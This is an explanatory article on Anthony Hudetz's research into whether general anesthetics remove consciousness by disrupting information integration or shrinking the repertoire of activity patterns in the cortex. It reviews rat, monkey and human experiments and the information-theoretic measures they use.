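# Anthony Hudetz's research on anesthesia and information integration in the cortex

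## Hudetz's career and the claim that anesthesia blocks integration

Anthony G. Hudetz is a neuroscientist and professor of anesthesiology at the University of Michigan who studies how general anesthetics remove consciousness, a question open since the first demonstration of ether anesthesia in 1846. At doses that abolish conscious perception, many automatic functions continue, and sensory areas of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, still react to sounds and lights. Hudetz argues that the drugs disrupt integration, the degree to which parts of the brain act on one another as a whole. He set out this view in *Consciousness and Anesthesia* (2008), a review written with the anesthesiologist Michael Alkire and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. They argued that consciousness can vanish either when cortical areas stop interacting or when they still respond together but with very few patterns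 of activity.

### Career

Hudetz trained in Budapest. Academic Tree's *Anthony G. Hudetz*, an entry in an online genealogy of researchers, lists a physics diploma in 1974, a doctorate from the Semmelweis University of Medicine in 1979 and a PhD from the Hungarian Academy of Sciences in 1985. It also lists posts at Semmelweis, Louisiana Tech University and the Medical College of Wisconsin in Milwaukee. He was still in Milwaukee in the summer of 2008, when he published the review *Are we unconscious during general anesthesia?* (2008), but had moved to Michigan by March 2016, according to a conference program on Newswise (2016).

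The anesthesiologist George Mashour founded Michigan's Center for Consciousness Science in 2014 and became its first director. He stepped down when he became head of the anesthesiology department in December 2019, according to Michigan Medicine. Hudetz is the current scientific director. The center's staff list, *Consciousness Science Faculty*, names him and the neuroimaging researcher Zirui Huang as co-directors, with Huang holding the title of director.

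One grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has supported Hudetz's experiments since August 1997, with a project period running to February 2025. In 2020 the project's general hypothesis was that anesthetics remove consciousness by disrupting functional integration across networks of cortical neurons, according to the grant's NIH RePORTER record, *General Anesthetics and Cerebral Cortical Sensory Integration*. By 2022 the NIH RePORTER record instead linked the loss of consciousness to changed firing patterns in local cortical circuits, which is a different claim from a failure of communication between distant areas. Both versions of the project used four drugs with different chemical actions: desflurane (inhaled), propofol (injected into a vein), dexmedetomidine and ketamine. The aim was to find a change in neurons that accompanies unconsciousness whichever drug produces it.

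### What anesthetics do and how researchers record it

Anesthetics act on ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane. They strengthen inhibition or weaken excitation, which makes neurons less likely to fire. Firing is sustained in the waking cortex, but at intermediate doses neurons begin to alternate, roughly once a second, between an active "up state" that resembles wakefulness and a "down state" in which all synaptic activity stops for a tenth of a second or more. Scalp recordings then show large slow waves like those of deep sleep. As the dose rises further, the up states shorten and the silences lengthen until the recording is nearly flat, with a brief burst of activity across the cortex every few seconds. This pattern is called burst suppression.

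Behavior also changes in steps, which Hudetz (2012) described in *General Anesthesia and Human Brain Connectivity*. Small doses usually impair thinking, attention and working memory first. At somewhat higher doses, people stop responding to speech, and anesthesiologists presume they are unconscious. Reflex reactions to painful stimuli disappear later, followed by burst suppression. Rats cannot follow spoken commands, so experimenters lay a rat on its back and check whether it turns upright. They use the loss of this righting reflex as a stand-in for loss of consciousness. In both species, these tests detect unresponsiveness, which does not prove that experience is absent.

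Three recording methods supply most of the evidence. Electrode arrays, which are sets of fine contacts that surgeons implant in the cortex, record spikes (the impulses of single neurons) and local field potentials (the summed voltage of the tissue around each contact). Hudetz's laboratory uses them to follow about one hundred neurons at a time, according to his Case Western Reserve University profile, *Anthony G. Hudetz, DBM, PhD*. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage from the scalp and tracks changes within milliseconds, but each electrode blends the activity of a very large number of neurons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain by measuring changes in blood oxygen, which lag seconds behind the activity of neurons. Hudetz thinks the patterns behind the stream of consciousness may last between a millisecond and a tenth of a second, which is too short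 for fMRI to follow directly.

Researchers use all three methods to estimate functional connectivity, the statistical dependence between activity at two sites. Functional connectivity does not show that one site acts on the other, because a third site can drive both. The influence of one site on another is called effective connectivity, and the best way to test for it is to stimulate one site and record from the other.

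### The case for two routes to unconsciousness

An overall drop in brain metabolism would be a simpler explanation for unconsciousness under anesthesia than a loss of integration, but it is not sufficient, because some neurological patients are conscious with substantially reduced metabolism. Propofol does cause such a drop. In 1995 Alkire's group gave volunteers propofol until they stopped responding to commands, and metabolism fell by 30 to 70 percent across the brain. Ketamine, however, raises metabolism in most regions. It is a weaker counterexample than the patients, because Hudetz suspects that it leaves some experience intact.

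The thalamus, a deep structure that relays signals to and from the cortex, was a more specific candidate. Most anesthetics depress it, and a tiny injection of nicotine into its central part can wake a rat that is still breathing an anesthetic. But Alkire and colleagues doubted that the thalamus switches consciousness on and off. Light sedation with the inhaled drug sevoflurane cut relative thalamic metabolism by 23 percent in people who were still awake and responsive. In patients with electrodes already in their brains, the cortical EEG changed the instant they lost consciousness, while thalamic activity changed little for another ten minutes. Removing an animal's cortex also eliminates the drugs' effects on its thalamus. More likely, a quiet thalamus mostly reflects a quiet cortex, though cortical areas may still need the thalamus to communicate with one another.

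According to the review, the part of the cortex most likely to be involved in loss of consciousness under anesthesia is a region toward the back where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, perhaps together with areas near the midline. Primary sensory areas often respond normally under anesthesia, and large injuries to the frontal lobes do not by themselves cause unconsciousness. But damage to the posterior junction on both sides leaves patients restless and showing no sign of perception.

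Anesthesia may remove consciousness by stopping these posterior areas from affecting one another, without silencing them. When people lose consciousness under anesthesia, fast EEG rhythms of 20 to 80 cycles per second become less coordinated between the front and back of the head. In rats, signals from higher cortical areas back to sensory areas, called feedback, weaken first. The cortex may be vulnerable to this kind of disruption because comparatively few of its connections are long. A drug that disrupts a few of these long connections could split the network into pieces, and in computer simulations this happens abruptly at a critical dose. In the animal recordings, however, long-range coordination declined gradually.

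The second route leaves the cortex connected. During burst suppression, a flash of light or a sound can set off a burst across the whole cortex, so its areas still respond together. But they respond in much the same way to every stimulus. The repertoire, or range of distinguishable activity patterns, has shrunk to something close to "on" and "off". Similarly, activity during generalized seizures is intense and highly synchronized, yet the patient is unconscious. However, burst suppression appears at higher doses, well after people stop responding, so it cannot by itself explain the initial loss of consciousness.

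Sleep experiments supplied less extreme evidence for both routes. Marcello Massimini and colleagues used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a magnetic pulse that excites the cortex through the skull, and recorded the EEG response. In waking volunteers, a pulse to the premotor cortex set off activity that traveled through a particular sequence of areas for about 300 milliseconds. In deep sleep, the response stayed near the stimulated spot and died out within 150 milliseconds, as expected from a loss of integration. A pulse over the midline parietal cortex during sleep instead triggered a large slow wave that spread over most of the cortex and looked like the waves that sleepers produce spontaneously. This stereotyped response fits a loss of repertoire.

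### The die analogy and integrated information

Alkire and colleagues used the analogy of a die to explain why either change should matter. In information theory, an outcome carries more information the more alternatives it rules out. If *N* outcomes are equally likely, learning which one occurred provides log₂ *N* bits. That is 1 bit for a coin, about 2.6 for an ordinary die, and about 40 for a die with a trillion faces. The average information over all possible outcomes is called entropy, and it measures how unpredictable a signal or a set of patterns is. The waking brain is like the trillion-faced die, where each face is a different firing pattern that rules out all the others when it occurs.

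Anesthesia can disrupt the trillion-faced die in two ways. If integration fails, the die breaks into many two-faced dice. Forty of them would still carry 40 bits in total, but each determines only its own outcome, and no single die selects one pattern from the trillion. If the repertoire collapses, the die stays whole but has only two faces left, so a roll yields only 1 bit.

The analogy comes from integrated information theory (IIT), Tononi's theory that consciousness is integrated information, meaning the information a system specifies as a whole beyond what its parts specify. IIT starts from the premise that experience is informative and unified. Even seeing pure darkness is informative, because it excludes every other scene a person could have seen. Experience is unified in that someone with an intact brain cannot see the left half of a scene independently of the right, or shapes independently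 of their colors. The theory therefore requires a conscious physical system to have many possible states and to distinguish among them as a whole. Failing either requirement is enough to lower consciousness. This would also explain why people can lose the cerebellum without losing consciousness, because the cerebellum consists of small modules that work almost independently.

The theory's measure of integrated information is Φ (phi). In 2008 it stood for the information generated when a system enters a particular state, beyond what its parts generate independently. Alkire and colleagues wrote that in practice researchers could measure Φ rigorously only in small, simulated systems. This is partly because there are so many ways to divide a system into parts. A system of *n* elements can be split in two in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 511 for ten neurons and more than 10²⁹ for one hundred neurons,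 about the number Hudetz records from a rat. An exact calculation also requires knowing how the system would behave from every possible state.

The review therefore proposed substitutes based on EEG, functional connectivity or responses to TMS. A consciousness monitor would have to look for both a loss of interaction and stereotyped responses, because either could cause unconsciousness, so functional connectivity alone is a poor test. Hudetz later pointed out that a fall in connectivity may mean areas have uncoupled, while a rise may mean they have locked into a few repeated patterns. If both results can be counted as support for a theory, neither is much evidence for it until researchers also measure the repertoire of patterns in the same brain at the same dose.

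IIT also needs separate support, because anesthetics could well work by breaking up cortical communication even if consciousness is not the same thing as integrated information. Alkire and colleagues acknowledged that many of the findings fit other theories, such as global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when many brain systems gain access to it.

### Related and rival accounts

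Mashour had reached a similar view while still training as an anesthesiologist. In neuroscience, "binding" is the process that joins separately handled features, such as a ball's color, shape and movement, into one perception. Mashour's "cognitive unbinding" hypothesis holds that anesthetics undo this process. He told Urban, in *What Happens in the Brain During Unconsciousness*, that the drugs leave the brain as a set of islands, each processing information in isolation, rather than turning it off. This matches the first of the two routes in the 2008 review. The hypothesis neither requires the repertoire of the whole cortex to shrink nor depends on IIT.

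Hudetz himself raised the possibility that even if communication does fail, the failure could be a side effect. A drug might dampen every region about equally, as in the "wet blanket" theory of anesthesia. Signals would then weaken a little at each step up from the sensory areas, so the highest areas would fail first even if they were no more sensitive to the drug than other areas.

*General Anesthesia*, a review of what anesthetics reveal about consciousness, rejects the idea that they all work by a single mechanism, because different drugs and doses produce different altered states. But it lists weaker connectivity between frontal and parietal areas and a narrower repertoire among the effects that most of these drugs seem to share.

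In the main rival account, anesthetics end consciousness by acting below the cortex. Mashour and Hudetz call this mechanism "bottom-up" in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms of General Anesthetics Modulate Different Dimensions of Consciousness* (2017). It involves the circuits for sleep and waking in the brainstem and the diencephalon, which includes the thalamus. Processing may also break down within small patches of cortex, leaving little information to send over long distances. And some patients may still have experiences while unresponsive, in which case the brain changes that accompany unresponsiveness need not be the ones that end consciousness.

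## Does anesthesia cut communication between cortical neurons?

### Feedback and the late response to light

Hudetz's group in Milwaukee tested whether anesthesia disrupts communication in the visual system of rats. In *Volatile anesthetics disrupt frontal-posterior recurrent information transfer at gamma frequencies in rat* (2005), Imas, Ropella and colleagues implanted electrodes in the visual, parietal and frontal cortex of six rats. They flashed a light every five seconds while raising the dose of halothane or isoflurane, two inhaled anesthetics.

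They used transfer entropy to estimate communication between these areas. Transfer entropy from area A to area B measures how much A's recent past improves a prediction of B's next state beyond what B's own past provides. Unlike a correlation, it has a direction, so it can separate feedforward signals from feedback. Like functional connectivity, though, it can be misleading when a third area drives both.

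In lightly sedated rats, feedforward and feedback transfer were about equal. At doses that produced unconsciousness, both rose at 30 cycles per second and fell at 50. The fall at 50 was larger for feedback, especially between frontal and posterior areas, but a larger loss in one frequency range is a weaker result than feedback failing first. The rise at 30 is also hard to reconcile with anesthesia simply cutting communication. Transfer was at or below the sedated level at every frequency only at high doses.

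Recordings of single neurons showed that signals from a flash still reach the cortex under anesthesia. In *Desflurane Selectively Suppresses Long-latency Cortical Neuronal Response to Flash in the Rat*, Hudetz, Vizuete and Imas (2009) followed 578 neurons in the visual cortex of eight rats at four concentrations of desflurane. A typical neuron fired most about 40 milliseconds after the flash, then gave a weaker response that began at around 150 milliseconds and lasted up to a second. As the concentration rose from 2 to 8 percent, firing before the flash fell by 77 percent and the late response by about 60 percent, but the early response stayed the same size. The share of active neurons with an early response rose from 70 to 92 percent.

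Hudetz and colleagues suggested that the late phase depends on feedback from higher areas. Other researchers had linked conscious sight to cortical activity roughly 130 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, which mostly falls within this phase. The group also discussed two other explanations. The late phase might arrive by a diffuse route through the brainstem and thalamus, since cooling part of the central thalamus can selectively abolish late responses. Or it might pass through more synapses than the early phase and so weaken more, as in the wet blanket theory.

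The experiment cannot establish which of these explanations is correct. It had no awake condition, and because the rats had been given a paralyzing drug, the group had to take the threshold for unconsciousness, between 4 and 6 percent, from earlier work. Results from other laboratories also differ. In monkeys under isoflurane, responses in the visual cortex lasted the full 300 milliseconds that the researchers examined, perhaps because they used a prolonged stimulus instead of a flash.

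Early responses also survive in the rat auditory cortex under isoflurane, as they do in vision under desflurane. Isoflurane greatly changed ongoing activity there but had only modest effects on the average response to sounds, according to *Preferential effect of isoflurane on top-down vs. bottom-up pathways in sensory cortex*.

In 2020 Hudetz's Michigan laboratory studied feedback again, this time calculating transfer entropy from spikes. It recorded them with sixteen wires in layers three and five of the rat's primary and secondary visual areas, which lie next to each other. Transfer entropy fell by 77 to 78 percent from wakefulness to 8 percent desflurane. An index of its direction, which slightly favored feedback in awake rats, fell by 89 percent overall and by 108 percent in layer five, where it then slightly favored feedforward transfer. The change in direction is less certain than the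 overall loss of transfer, because the index's standard deviation in awake rats was larger than its average. The overall loss suggests that anesthesia can disconnect neighboring sensory areas as well as the front and back of the brain.

Ketamine has a similar effect. In *Disruption of corticocortical information transfer during ketamine anesthesia in the primate brain*, Schroeder, Irwin and colleagues recorded from connected cortical areas in macaque monkeys and found that ketamine disrupted the transfer of information between them, although the primary sensory cortex still represented the stimulus. But if Hudetz is right that ketamine leaves some experience intact, disrupting this transfer does not always cause unconsciousness.

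Feedback may be vulnerable to anesthesia partly because of where it reaches pyramidal neurons, the cortex's main excitatory cells. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026) describes it as arriving at their long upper branches, the apical dendrites. One class of inhibitory neurons regulates these branches. A drug that strengthens inhibition could therefore weaken feedback while sparing signals from the thalamus, but none of the rat recordings above tested this.

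### What "integration" measures

Transfer entropy compares two signals at a time. To describe a whole group of neurons, Hudetz's laboratory used a quantity called integration. The calculation divides a recording into bins of one millisecond and notes which neurons fired in each bin. Integration is then

I(X) = Σ H(xᵢ) − H(X)

where H(xᵢ) is the entropy of neuron *i* on its own and H(X) is the joint entropy of the patterns that all the neurons form together. The difference shows how much less varied the group is than it would be if its members fired independently.

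If two neurons each fire in half of the bins, each has an entropy of 1 bit. The first term is then 2 bits, and integration depends only on how often the two neurons fire in the same bin.

| How the two neurons fire | Patterns that occur | Joint entropy | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| In agreement in 90% of bins | 4 | about 1.47 bits | about 0.53 bits |
| In perfect synchrony | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

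In the 90 percent case, the neurons fire together in 45 percent of bins, are silent together in another 45 percent, and show each of the two mismatched patterns in 5 percent. With perfect synchrony, only the two matching patterns remain, and integration is at its maximum. The measure therefore peaks when the repertoire is smallest, a state that Alkire and colleagues compared to a die with two faces. The measure differs from Φ partly for this reason and partly because it describes correlations, not causal influence.

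The link between high integration and a small repertoire matters because anesthetics can make activity in neighboring patches of cortex more alike. In *Cross-approximate entropy of cortical local field potentials quantifies effects of anesthesia*, Kreuzer, Hentschke and colleagues (2010) compared field potentials at closely spaced sites in three rats. A measure of how independent the signals were fell as anesthesia deepened. At the dose that stops half of subjects from moving in response to a painful stimulus, it had fallen by about 70 percent under isoflurane and enflurane, and by 50 percent under halothane.

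Hudetz's Michigan group found something similar in single neurons when it measured population coupling, the degree to which a neuron fires when its neighbors do. At the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), Lee, Wang and Hudetz presented work on eight rats, based on the prediction that anesthesia constrains neurons to follow the population. In a fuller study in 2021, desflurane lowered firing rates and raised population coupling. A neuron that fires mostly when its neighbors do adds little information of its own. But these neurons were still coupled to their neighbors, so "disconnection" describes the change poorly.

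### Stimulating the brainstem

In *Brainstem stimulation augments information integration in the cerebral cortex of desflurane-anesthetized rats* (2014), Pillay, Vizuete and colleagues tried to raise integration while the rats were still breathing desflurane. They tested eight rats at concentrations of 3.5 and 4.5 percent, and six of them at 6 percent. The righting reflex was barely present at 3.5 percent and absent at 4.5. Once a minute, the researchers sent a three-second train of electrical pulses into the pontine reticular nucleus, part of the brainstem system that keeps the cortex aroused. They compared spikes in the parietal and secondary visual cortex during the 14 seconds before and after each train.

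As a check on integration, they also calculated interaction entropy, E(X) = H(Xₛ) − H(X), where Xₛ is the same recordings with the spike trains shifted relative to one another by random amounts of time. Each neuron keeps its firing rate, but its spikes coincide with those of other neurons only by chance. The two measures are equal for the two neurons in the table. They differ somewhat in real recordings because shifting the spike trains does not remove correlations perfectly.

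In the parietal cortex, integration rose 5.4-fold after stimulation, interaction entropy rose fivefold, and the number of unique firing patterns rose from 67 to 86. Firing rates and the number of active neurons did not change, so extra spikes cannot explain these increases. The kind of synchrony that raises the formula's result cannot explain them alone either, because it would have reduced the number of patterns.

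Only the ratios between the published values are usable, because the values themselves are impossibly large. Integration averages from 1.13 to 6.12 × 10³ bits per bin, but *n* neurons can carry at most *n* bits in each bin, and sixteen wires record a few dozen neurons at most. A minus sign missing from the exponent would explain the figures.

Flashes of light alone did not alter integration at any dose. When they followed the brainstem pulses, integration in the secondary visual cortex rose by 90 percent at 3.5 percent desflurane and by 114 percent at 4.5 percent, even though the size and timing of the neurons' responses to the flash stayed the same. The anesthetized cortex could evidently support stronger interactions than it showed at rest.

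The implications for consciousness are less clear. The researchers had chosen a current that changed the EEG without causing gross movement, so the rats gave no behavioral sign of waking. Pillay and colleagues speculated that stimulation might have moved the rats toward a state like dreaming sleep, with experience but no response. It is equally possible that local integration can increase fivefold without restoring any experience.

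Deeper anesthesia also did not reduce integration, which was no lower at 6 percent desflurane than at 3.5 percent, although the righting reflex disappeared between those doses. Pillay and colleagues did not record awake rats, so integration might already have fallen by 3.5 percent, or it might never have fallen much. In a 2015 experiment that included wakefulness, the same laboratory found lower integration at 6 and 8 percent desflurane than at 4 percent and below, which better supports Hudetz's position.

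### Stimulating the cortex directly

None of these recordings tested whether one cortical neuron influences another. Vizuete and colleagues (2012), in *Monosynaptic functional connectivity in cerebral cortex during wakefulness and under graded levels*, came closer by looking for pairs in which one neuron tended to fire a few milliseconds after the other, as it would across a single synapse. They recorded 434 neurons in seven awake rats, then compared wakefulness with three levels of desflurane. The drug weakened excitatory connections more than inhibitory ones. The method still cannot rule out a common input that reaches one neuron a few milliseconds before the other.

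Twelve years later, in *Microstimulation reveals anesthetic state-dependent effective connectivity of neurons in cerebral cortex*, Hudetz (2024) used electrical pulses to test effective connectivity. He implanted a grid of 32 electrodes, 0.25 millimeters apart, in the primary visual cortex of nine rats and recorded 160 neurons. He lowered the desflurane concentration from 6 percent to 4, 2.5 and then zero. At each concentration he stimulated the electrodes one by one in random order, 80 times each, and recorded from all the others.

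A pulse typically made neurons fire more for up to 10 milliseconds and less for the next 90. Hudetz mapped effective connectivity by drawing an arrow from the stimulated site to every neuron whose firing changed 1 to 4 milliseconds after the pulse, about the time a signal needs to cross one synapse. The map had far fewer arrows under desflurane than in wakefulness. Inhibitory neurons accounted for much of the difference. Many responded across the grid in awake rats, but very few did under anesthesia. The number of excitatory neurons that responded did not change significantly.

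Hudetz also counted small circuits, or motifs, made of one, two or three connections that he inferred from spike timing. After stimulation, the number of single connections hardly depended on the dose, but motifs with three became much rarer as anesthesia deepened. He concluded that the network had reorganized rather than simply losing connections at random. If so, anesthesia could stop signals from traveling along chains of neurons while leaving many individual connections in place.

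Some of the thinning in connections could come from neurons falling silent. Active neurons were present at 63 percent of the electrode sites in wakefulness but only 40 percent at 6 percent desflurane, or about 20 sites compared with 13. Twenty sites allow 380 one-way connections between pairs, while 13 allow only 156. Hudetz doubted that lower firing was the main cause, because stimuli often produce strong firing even in deep anesthesia. In this experiment, however, the peak firing rate of excitatory neurons after a pulse fell from 6.5 spikes per second in wakefulness to 2.3 at 6 percent desflurane.

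The experiment gives good evidence that a standard pulse influences nearby neurons less under desflurane. It cannot show what happens to feedback from the parietal or frontal cortex, because the grid was little more than a millimeter wide. A pulse also excites an unknown number of cells and passing fibers, and it may affect some neurons through the electric field instead of through synapses.

The study also cannot show that connectivity collapsed when the rats lost consciousness. Hudetz did not test their reflexes and relied on earlier work, which associated an anesthetic concentration of 2.5 percent with conscious sedation, about 4 percent with the transition to unconsciousness, and 6 percent with unconsciousness. The response of inhibitory neurons was already significantly weaker at 2.5 percent than in wakefulness, so at least part of the change appeared at a dose at which rats are probably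 still conscious.

In *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (2021), Arena, Comolatti and colleagues delivered electrical pulses inside the rat brain and recorded the EEG. The response was highly complex during wakefulness and far simpler under propofol and sevoflurane. This extends the local result to activity across the cortex and to two more drugs, although EEG cannot show which neurons stopped responding.

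### Broken links or a weaker source

Transfer entropy can fall sharply even when a connection still works. Wollstadt and colleagues (2017), in *Breakdown of local information processing may underlie isoflurane anesthesia effects*, pointed out that an area cannot transmit more information than it contains. If one neuron fires unpredictably in half of all time bins and a second neuron copies it perfectly one bin later, the transfer is 1 bit per bin. If a drug makes the first neuron fire in only one bin out of a hundred, its entropy and the transfer both drop to about 0.08 bits per bin, a 92 percent fall, even though the second neuron still copies it perfectly.

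Wollstadt and colleagues found that in two ferrets under isoflurane, the entropy of the source areas fell and their activity became more predictable from its own past. They argued that these local changes explained the loss of information transfer better than a decoupling of areas did, and noted that isoflurane acts mainly on synapses within local circuits rather than those of long-distance fibers. Two animals are a small sample, but *Arousal system stimulation and anesthetic state alter visuoparietal connectivity* (2023) describes a related change between the secondary visual and parietal cortex. Among the most stably connected sites, a higher anesthetic level made activity more predictable from its own past, and arousal stimulation made it less so.

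*The Effect of Desflurane on Neuronal Communication at a Central Synapse* found that desflurane reduced the information neurons passed on at a single synapse in the cerebellum. The drug made their spikes more regular but did not silence them. People can lose the cerebellum without losing consciousness, so this effect is evidently not specific to the tissue that consciousness requires.

The objection applies to the 2005 and 2020 results from Hudetz's laboratory. If the higher areas lost more of their own information, that could explain why feedback signals decreased more than feedforward signals. Pinzuti, Wollstadt and colleagues later reported in *Information theoretic evidence for layer- and frequency-specific changes in cortical information processing* that such changes under anesthesia differ between cortical layers and frequencies, so a single figure for a whole area can hide these differences.

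Microstimulation avoids part of the difficulty because the experimenter delivers the same pulse at every dose of desflurane, so a weaker pulse cannot explain the weaker response in Hudetz's 2024 experiment. But the neurons could have been harder to excite, and Hudetz took the sparse maps as a sign of reduced excitability. On both accounts, desflurane changes how local circuits respond, and less information travels between areas as a result.

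The original cause may also lie outside the cortex. In 2021 André Bastos, Earl Miller and colleagues electrically stimulated the central thalamus of monkeys kept unconscious with propofol. The animals showed signs of waking while still receiving the drug, and their cortical activity moved back toward its waking pattern, so the cortical connections were evidently still usable. The result fits the "bottom-up" account but does not prove it, since strong stimulation of the thalamus might also compensate for the drug's direct effects on the cortex.

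Wakefulness does not seem to require fully restored communication. *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* reports that in rats under sevoflurane, connectivity in fast EEG rhythms fell in both directions between the frontal and parietal cortex. After the drug had worn off, one group of rats was awake, but its connectivity was still significantly below the original waking level.

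## Does anesthesia shrink the range of brain activity patterns?

In the second route to unconsciousness described in the 2008 review, the brain's repertoire of activity patterns shrinks, whether or not its areas still communicate. Hudetz tested this prediction in two experiments on rats, published a year apart. The repertoire shrank in whole-brain fMRI scans under propofol, but not in electrical recordings from the visual cortex under desflurane.

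### Opposite results in rats

Hudetz, Liu and Pillay reported the fMRI experiment in *Dynamic repertoire of intrinsic brain states is reduced in propofol-induced unconsciousness* (2015). They scanned rats given propofol at 20 milligrams per kilogram per hour, which left the animals sedated but conscious, and at 40, which made them unconscious. They slid a time window along each 30-minute recording and counted the active voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan. One count covered voxels whose signals rose and fell with those of their neighbors, and the other covered voxels whose signals crossed a threshold at the same time.

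They measured the repertoire by the variance of each count over time. If a count is 100, 300 and 500 in three successive windows, its variance is about 26,700. If it is 200, 300 and 400, the swings are half as large and the variance is about 6,700, a fall of 75 percent. Doubling the propofol dose reduced the variance by a similar proportion, 78 percent for the first count and 76 percent for the second.

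Variance is an indirect measure of repertoire, however. A brain that alternated between two patterns, one of 100 voxels and one of 500, would have a large variance, while a brain that passed through a thousand different patterns of 300 voxels each would have none. Hudetz, Liu and Pillay also counted unique states, a measure closer to the 2008 review's idea of repertoire, and the count fell by only 20 percent.

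The comparison state was sedation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the waking repertoire the lower dose had already removed. Yuncong Ma, Christina Hamilton and Nanyin Zhang at Pennsylvania State University did scan awake rats, according to Medical Xpress' *How does brain functional connectivity change from the awake to unconscious state?* (2017). They found that some fairly stable connectivity patterns recur both in wakefulness and under anesthesia, so the drug does not replace the whole waking repertoire.

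Hudetz, Vizuete and colleagues (2016) also included wakefulness in *Repertoire of mesoscopic cortical activity is not reduced during anesthesia*. They recorded field potentials from 64 contacts in the primary visual cortex of unrestrained rats while lowering desflurane from 8 percent to 6, 4, 2 and zero. They counted each cluster of adjoining contacts where the voltage turned negative as one pattern. They then sorted the patterns by similarity with K-means clustering, which assigns every item to one of a fixed number of classes.

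The same classes appeared at every dose and in wakefulness, and only their proportions changed. Pattern sizes varied least in awake rats, where their variance was 76 percent lower and their entropy 24 percent lower than at 8 percent desflurane. Neither measure changed much as the rats recovered consciousness. The number of patterns was not a good marker of consciousness either, because it was 120 percent higher in both wakefulness and deep anesthesia than at the doses in between.

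The repertoire can shrink even if the same classes remain, because a few may come to dominate. A roll of a fair six-sided die carries about 2.6 bits. If the die lands on one face three-quarters of the time and on the other five equally often, all six faces still come up, but a roll carries only about 1.4 bits. The entropy of pattern sizes is evidence against such a loss in the visual cortex, although size doesn't capture where on the array a pattern occurred. The high variance at 8 percent is poor evidence of a rich repertoire, because the rats were in burst suppression at that dose, which produces high variance with very few patterns.

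### Criticality and the power law

The 2016 experiment also tested an idea from physics. A system is critical when it is on the verge of changing state, like water at its freezing point. *A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework of altered states* (Gervais, Boucher and colleagues, 2023) examines the hypothesis that a healthy conscious brain operates near a critical point. Small disturbances can then spread at every scale, which should give the brain both long-range communication and a wide repertoire of activity patterns. Anesthesia would remove consciousness by moving the brain away from the critical point.

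Researchers often look for criticality in neuronal avalanches, in which activity in one place sets off activity in others. Let *m* be the average number of further spikes that one spike triggers. Activity tends to die out if *m* is below 1 and to grow if it is above 1. The critical value is exactly 1. In a simple model where the number of triggered spikes follows a Poisson distribution, the probability of an avalanche of *s* spikes is

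P(s) = e⁻ᵐˢ (ms)ˢ⁻¹ / s!

When *m* is 1 and *s* is large, this is approximately s⁻¹·⁵ / √(2π). This relationship is a power law, which forms a straight line with a slope of −1.5 on logarithmic axes. Avalanches become about 2.8 times rarer each time their size doubles, whether from 50 to 100 spikes or from 500 to 1,000, so no size is typical. If *m* is below 1, large avalanches are much rarer than under the power law.

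Hudetz and colleagues found that pattern sizes followed the power law, with its slope of −1.5, at 8 and 6 percent desflurane and departed from it at lighter levels. The hypothesis had predicted the reverse, that the power law would hold in wakefulness and break down under anesthesia. The group concluded that neither criticality nor the repertoire at this "mesoscopic" scale, between single neurons and whole brain areas, appears to explain how anesthetics suppress consciousness. The explanation might lie in larger networks, in subtler features of the activity or outside the primary sensory cortex.

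Other animal experiments have given mixed results. In experiments that Gervais and colleagues reviewed, avalanches in 14 rats followed a power law in wakefulness but not under ketamine and xylazine, while avalanches in four cats and a monkey followed a power law both in wakefulness and under isoflurane. A study of field potentials in cats, monkeys and people found no power law in any recording. Human studies of anesthesia more consistently indicate a departure from criticality, but they used measures other than avalanches. A 64-contact array also covers only a small range of avalanche sizes, which makes a power law hard to distinguish from other steep curves.

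### Why the results differ

The 2015 and 2016 experiments differed in scale, and the repertoire might shrink across the whole brain without shrinking within a small patch of cortex. But in 2019 Michael Wenzel, Rafael Yuste and colleagues reported a loss within local circuits too, according to Neuroscience News' *How our brain generates consciousness; and loses it*. They recorded populations of individual neurons in mice and in two patients. During anesthesia the cortex had fewer distinguishable microstates, meaning patterns of activity across the recorded cells. Neurons that normally fired together in groups also fired more independently.

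These two changes need not occur together. Ten neurons that each fire at random in half of all time bins have a joint entropy of 10 bits, the maximum for ten neurons, so independence alone would widen the repertoire. A drop in firing could reconcile the findings. If each of the ten neurons fires in only one bin in a hundred, their joint entropy is about 0.8 bits even though they are still independent. The fragmentation is harder to fit with the Michigan group's finding that desflurane ties neurons more closely to the activity of their neighbors.

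The type of signal may explain more of the disagreement. Different firing patterns can produce the same field potential. Ten neurons near a contact can fire or stay silent in 1,024 combinations, but the 2016 analysis recorded only whether the voltage at that contact was in a negative phase. Anesthesia could remove most of those firing combinations without removing any class of voltage pattern. fMRI is too slow to detect brief patterns.

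Brain area is a less convincing explanation, because the 2015 analysis predicted some of the largest losses of variance in the visual cortex, where the 2016 experiment found no loss of repertoire. The drug could matter more, since Hudetz used propofol in the first experiment and desflurane in the second. In one monkey described in the Gervais review, propofol sharply restricted the size and duration of avalanches, while ketamine had little effect on them.

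Defining a pattern differently can reverse the result, even with the same drug and brain area. Lee, Wang and Hudetz (2020), in *State-dependent cortical unit activity reflects dynamic brain state transitions in anesthesia*, also recorded from 64 contacts in the rat visual cortex under desflurane, but they analyzed spikes. They calculated sample entropy, which is low when similar stretches of activity tend to be followed by similar activity. It was highest in the state typical of wakefulness and lowest in burst suppression, whereas the entropy of pattern sizes in the 2016 study changed in the opposite direction. Sample entropy measures how predictable the population's firing is over time, and the 2016 measure describes how much the patterns vary in size, so neither alone measures the repertoire described in the 2008 review.

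### Changes of state at a fixed dose

Lee and colleagues also questioned the usual practice of treating each dose as one brain state. They recorded 251 neurons in seven rats, usually for 20 minutes at each desflurane concentration (6, 4, 2 and 0 percent). They divided the recordings into ten-second segments and described each by five features of its spiking, including the number of spikes, the irregularity of their timing and the longest quiet period. A clustering program then grouped similar segments without using the dose, and five groups gave the best fit.

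Four of the five states occurred at more than one anesthetic concentration, and the cortex shifted between them spontaneously. In one rat at 6 percent desflurane, slow waves and quiet periods suddenly increased midway through the recording for no evident reason. Burst suppression took up only 61 percent of the time at that dose. But on average, states with less firing and longer silences became more common as the dose rose.

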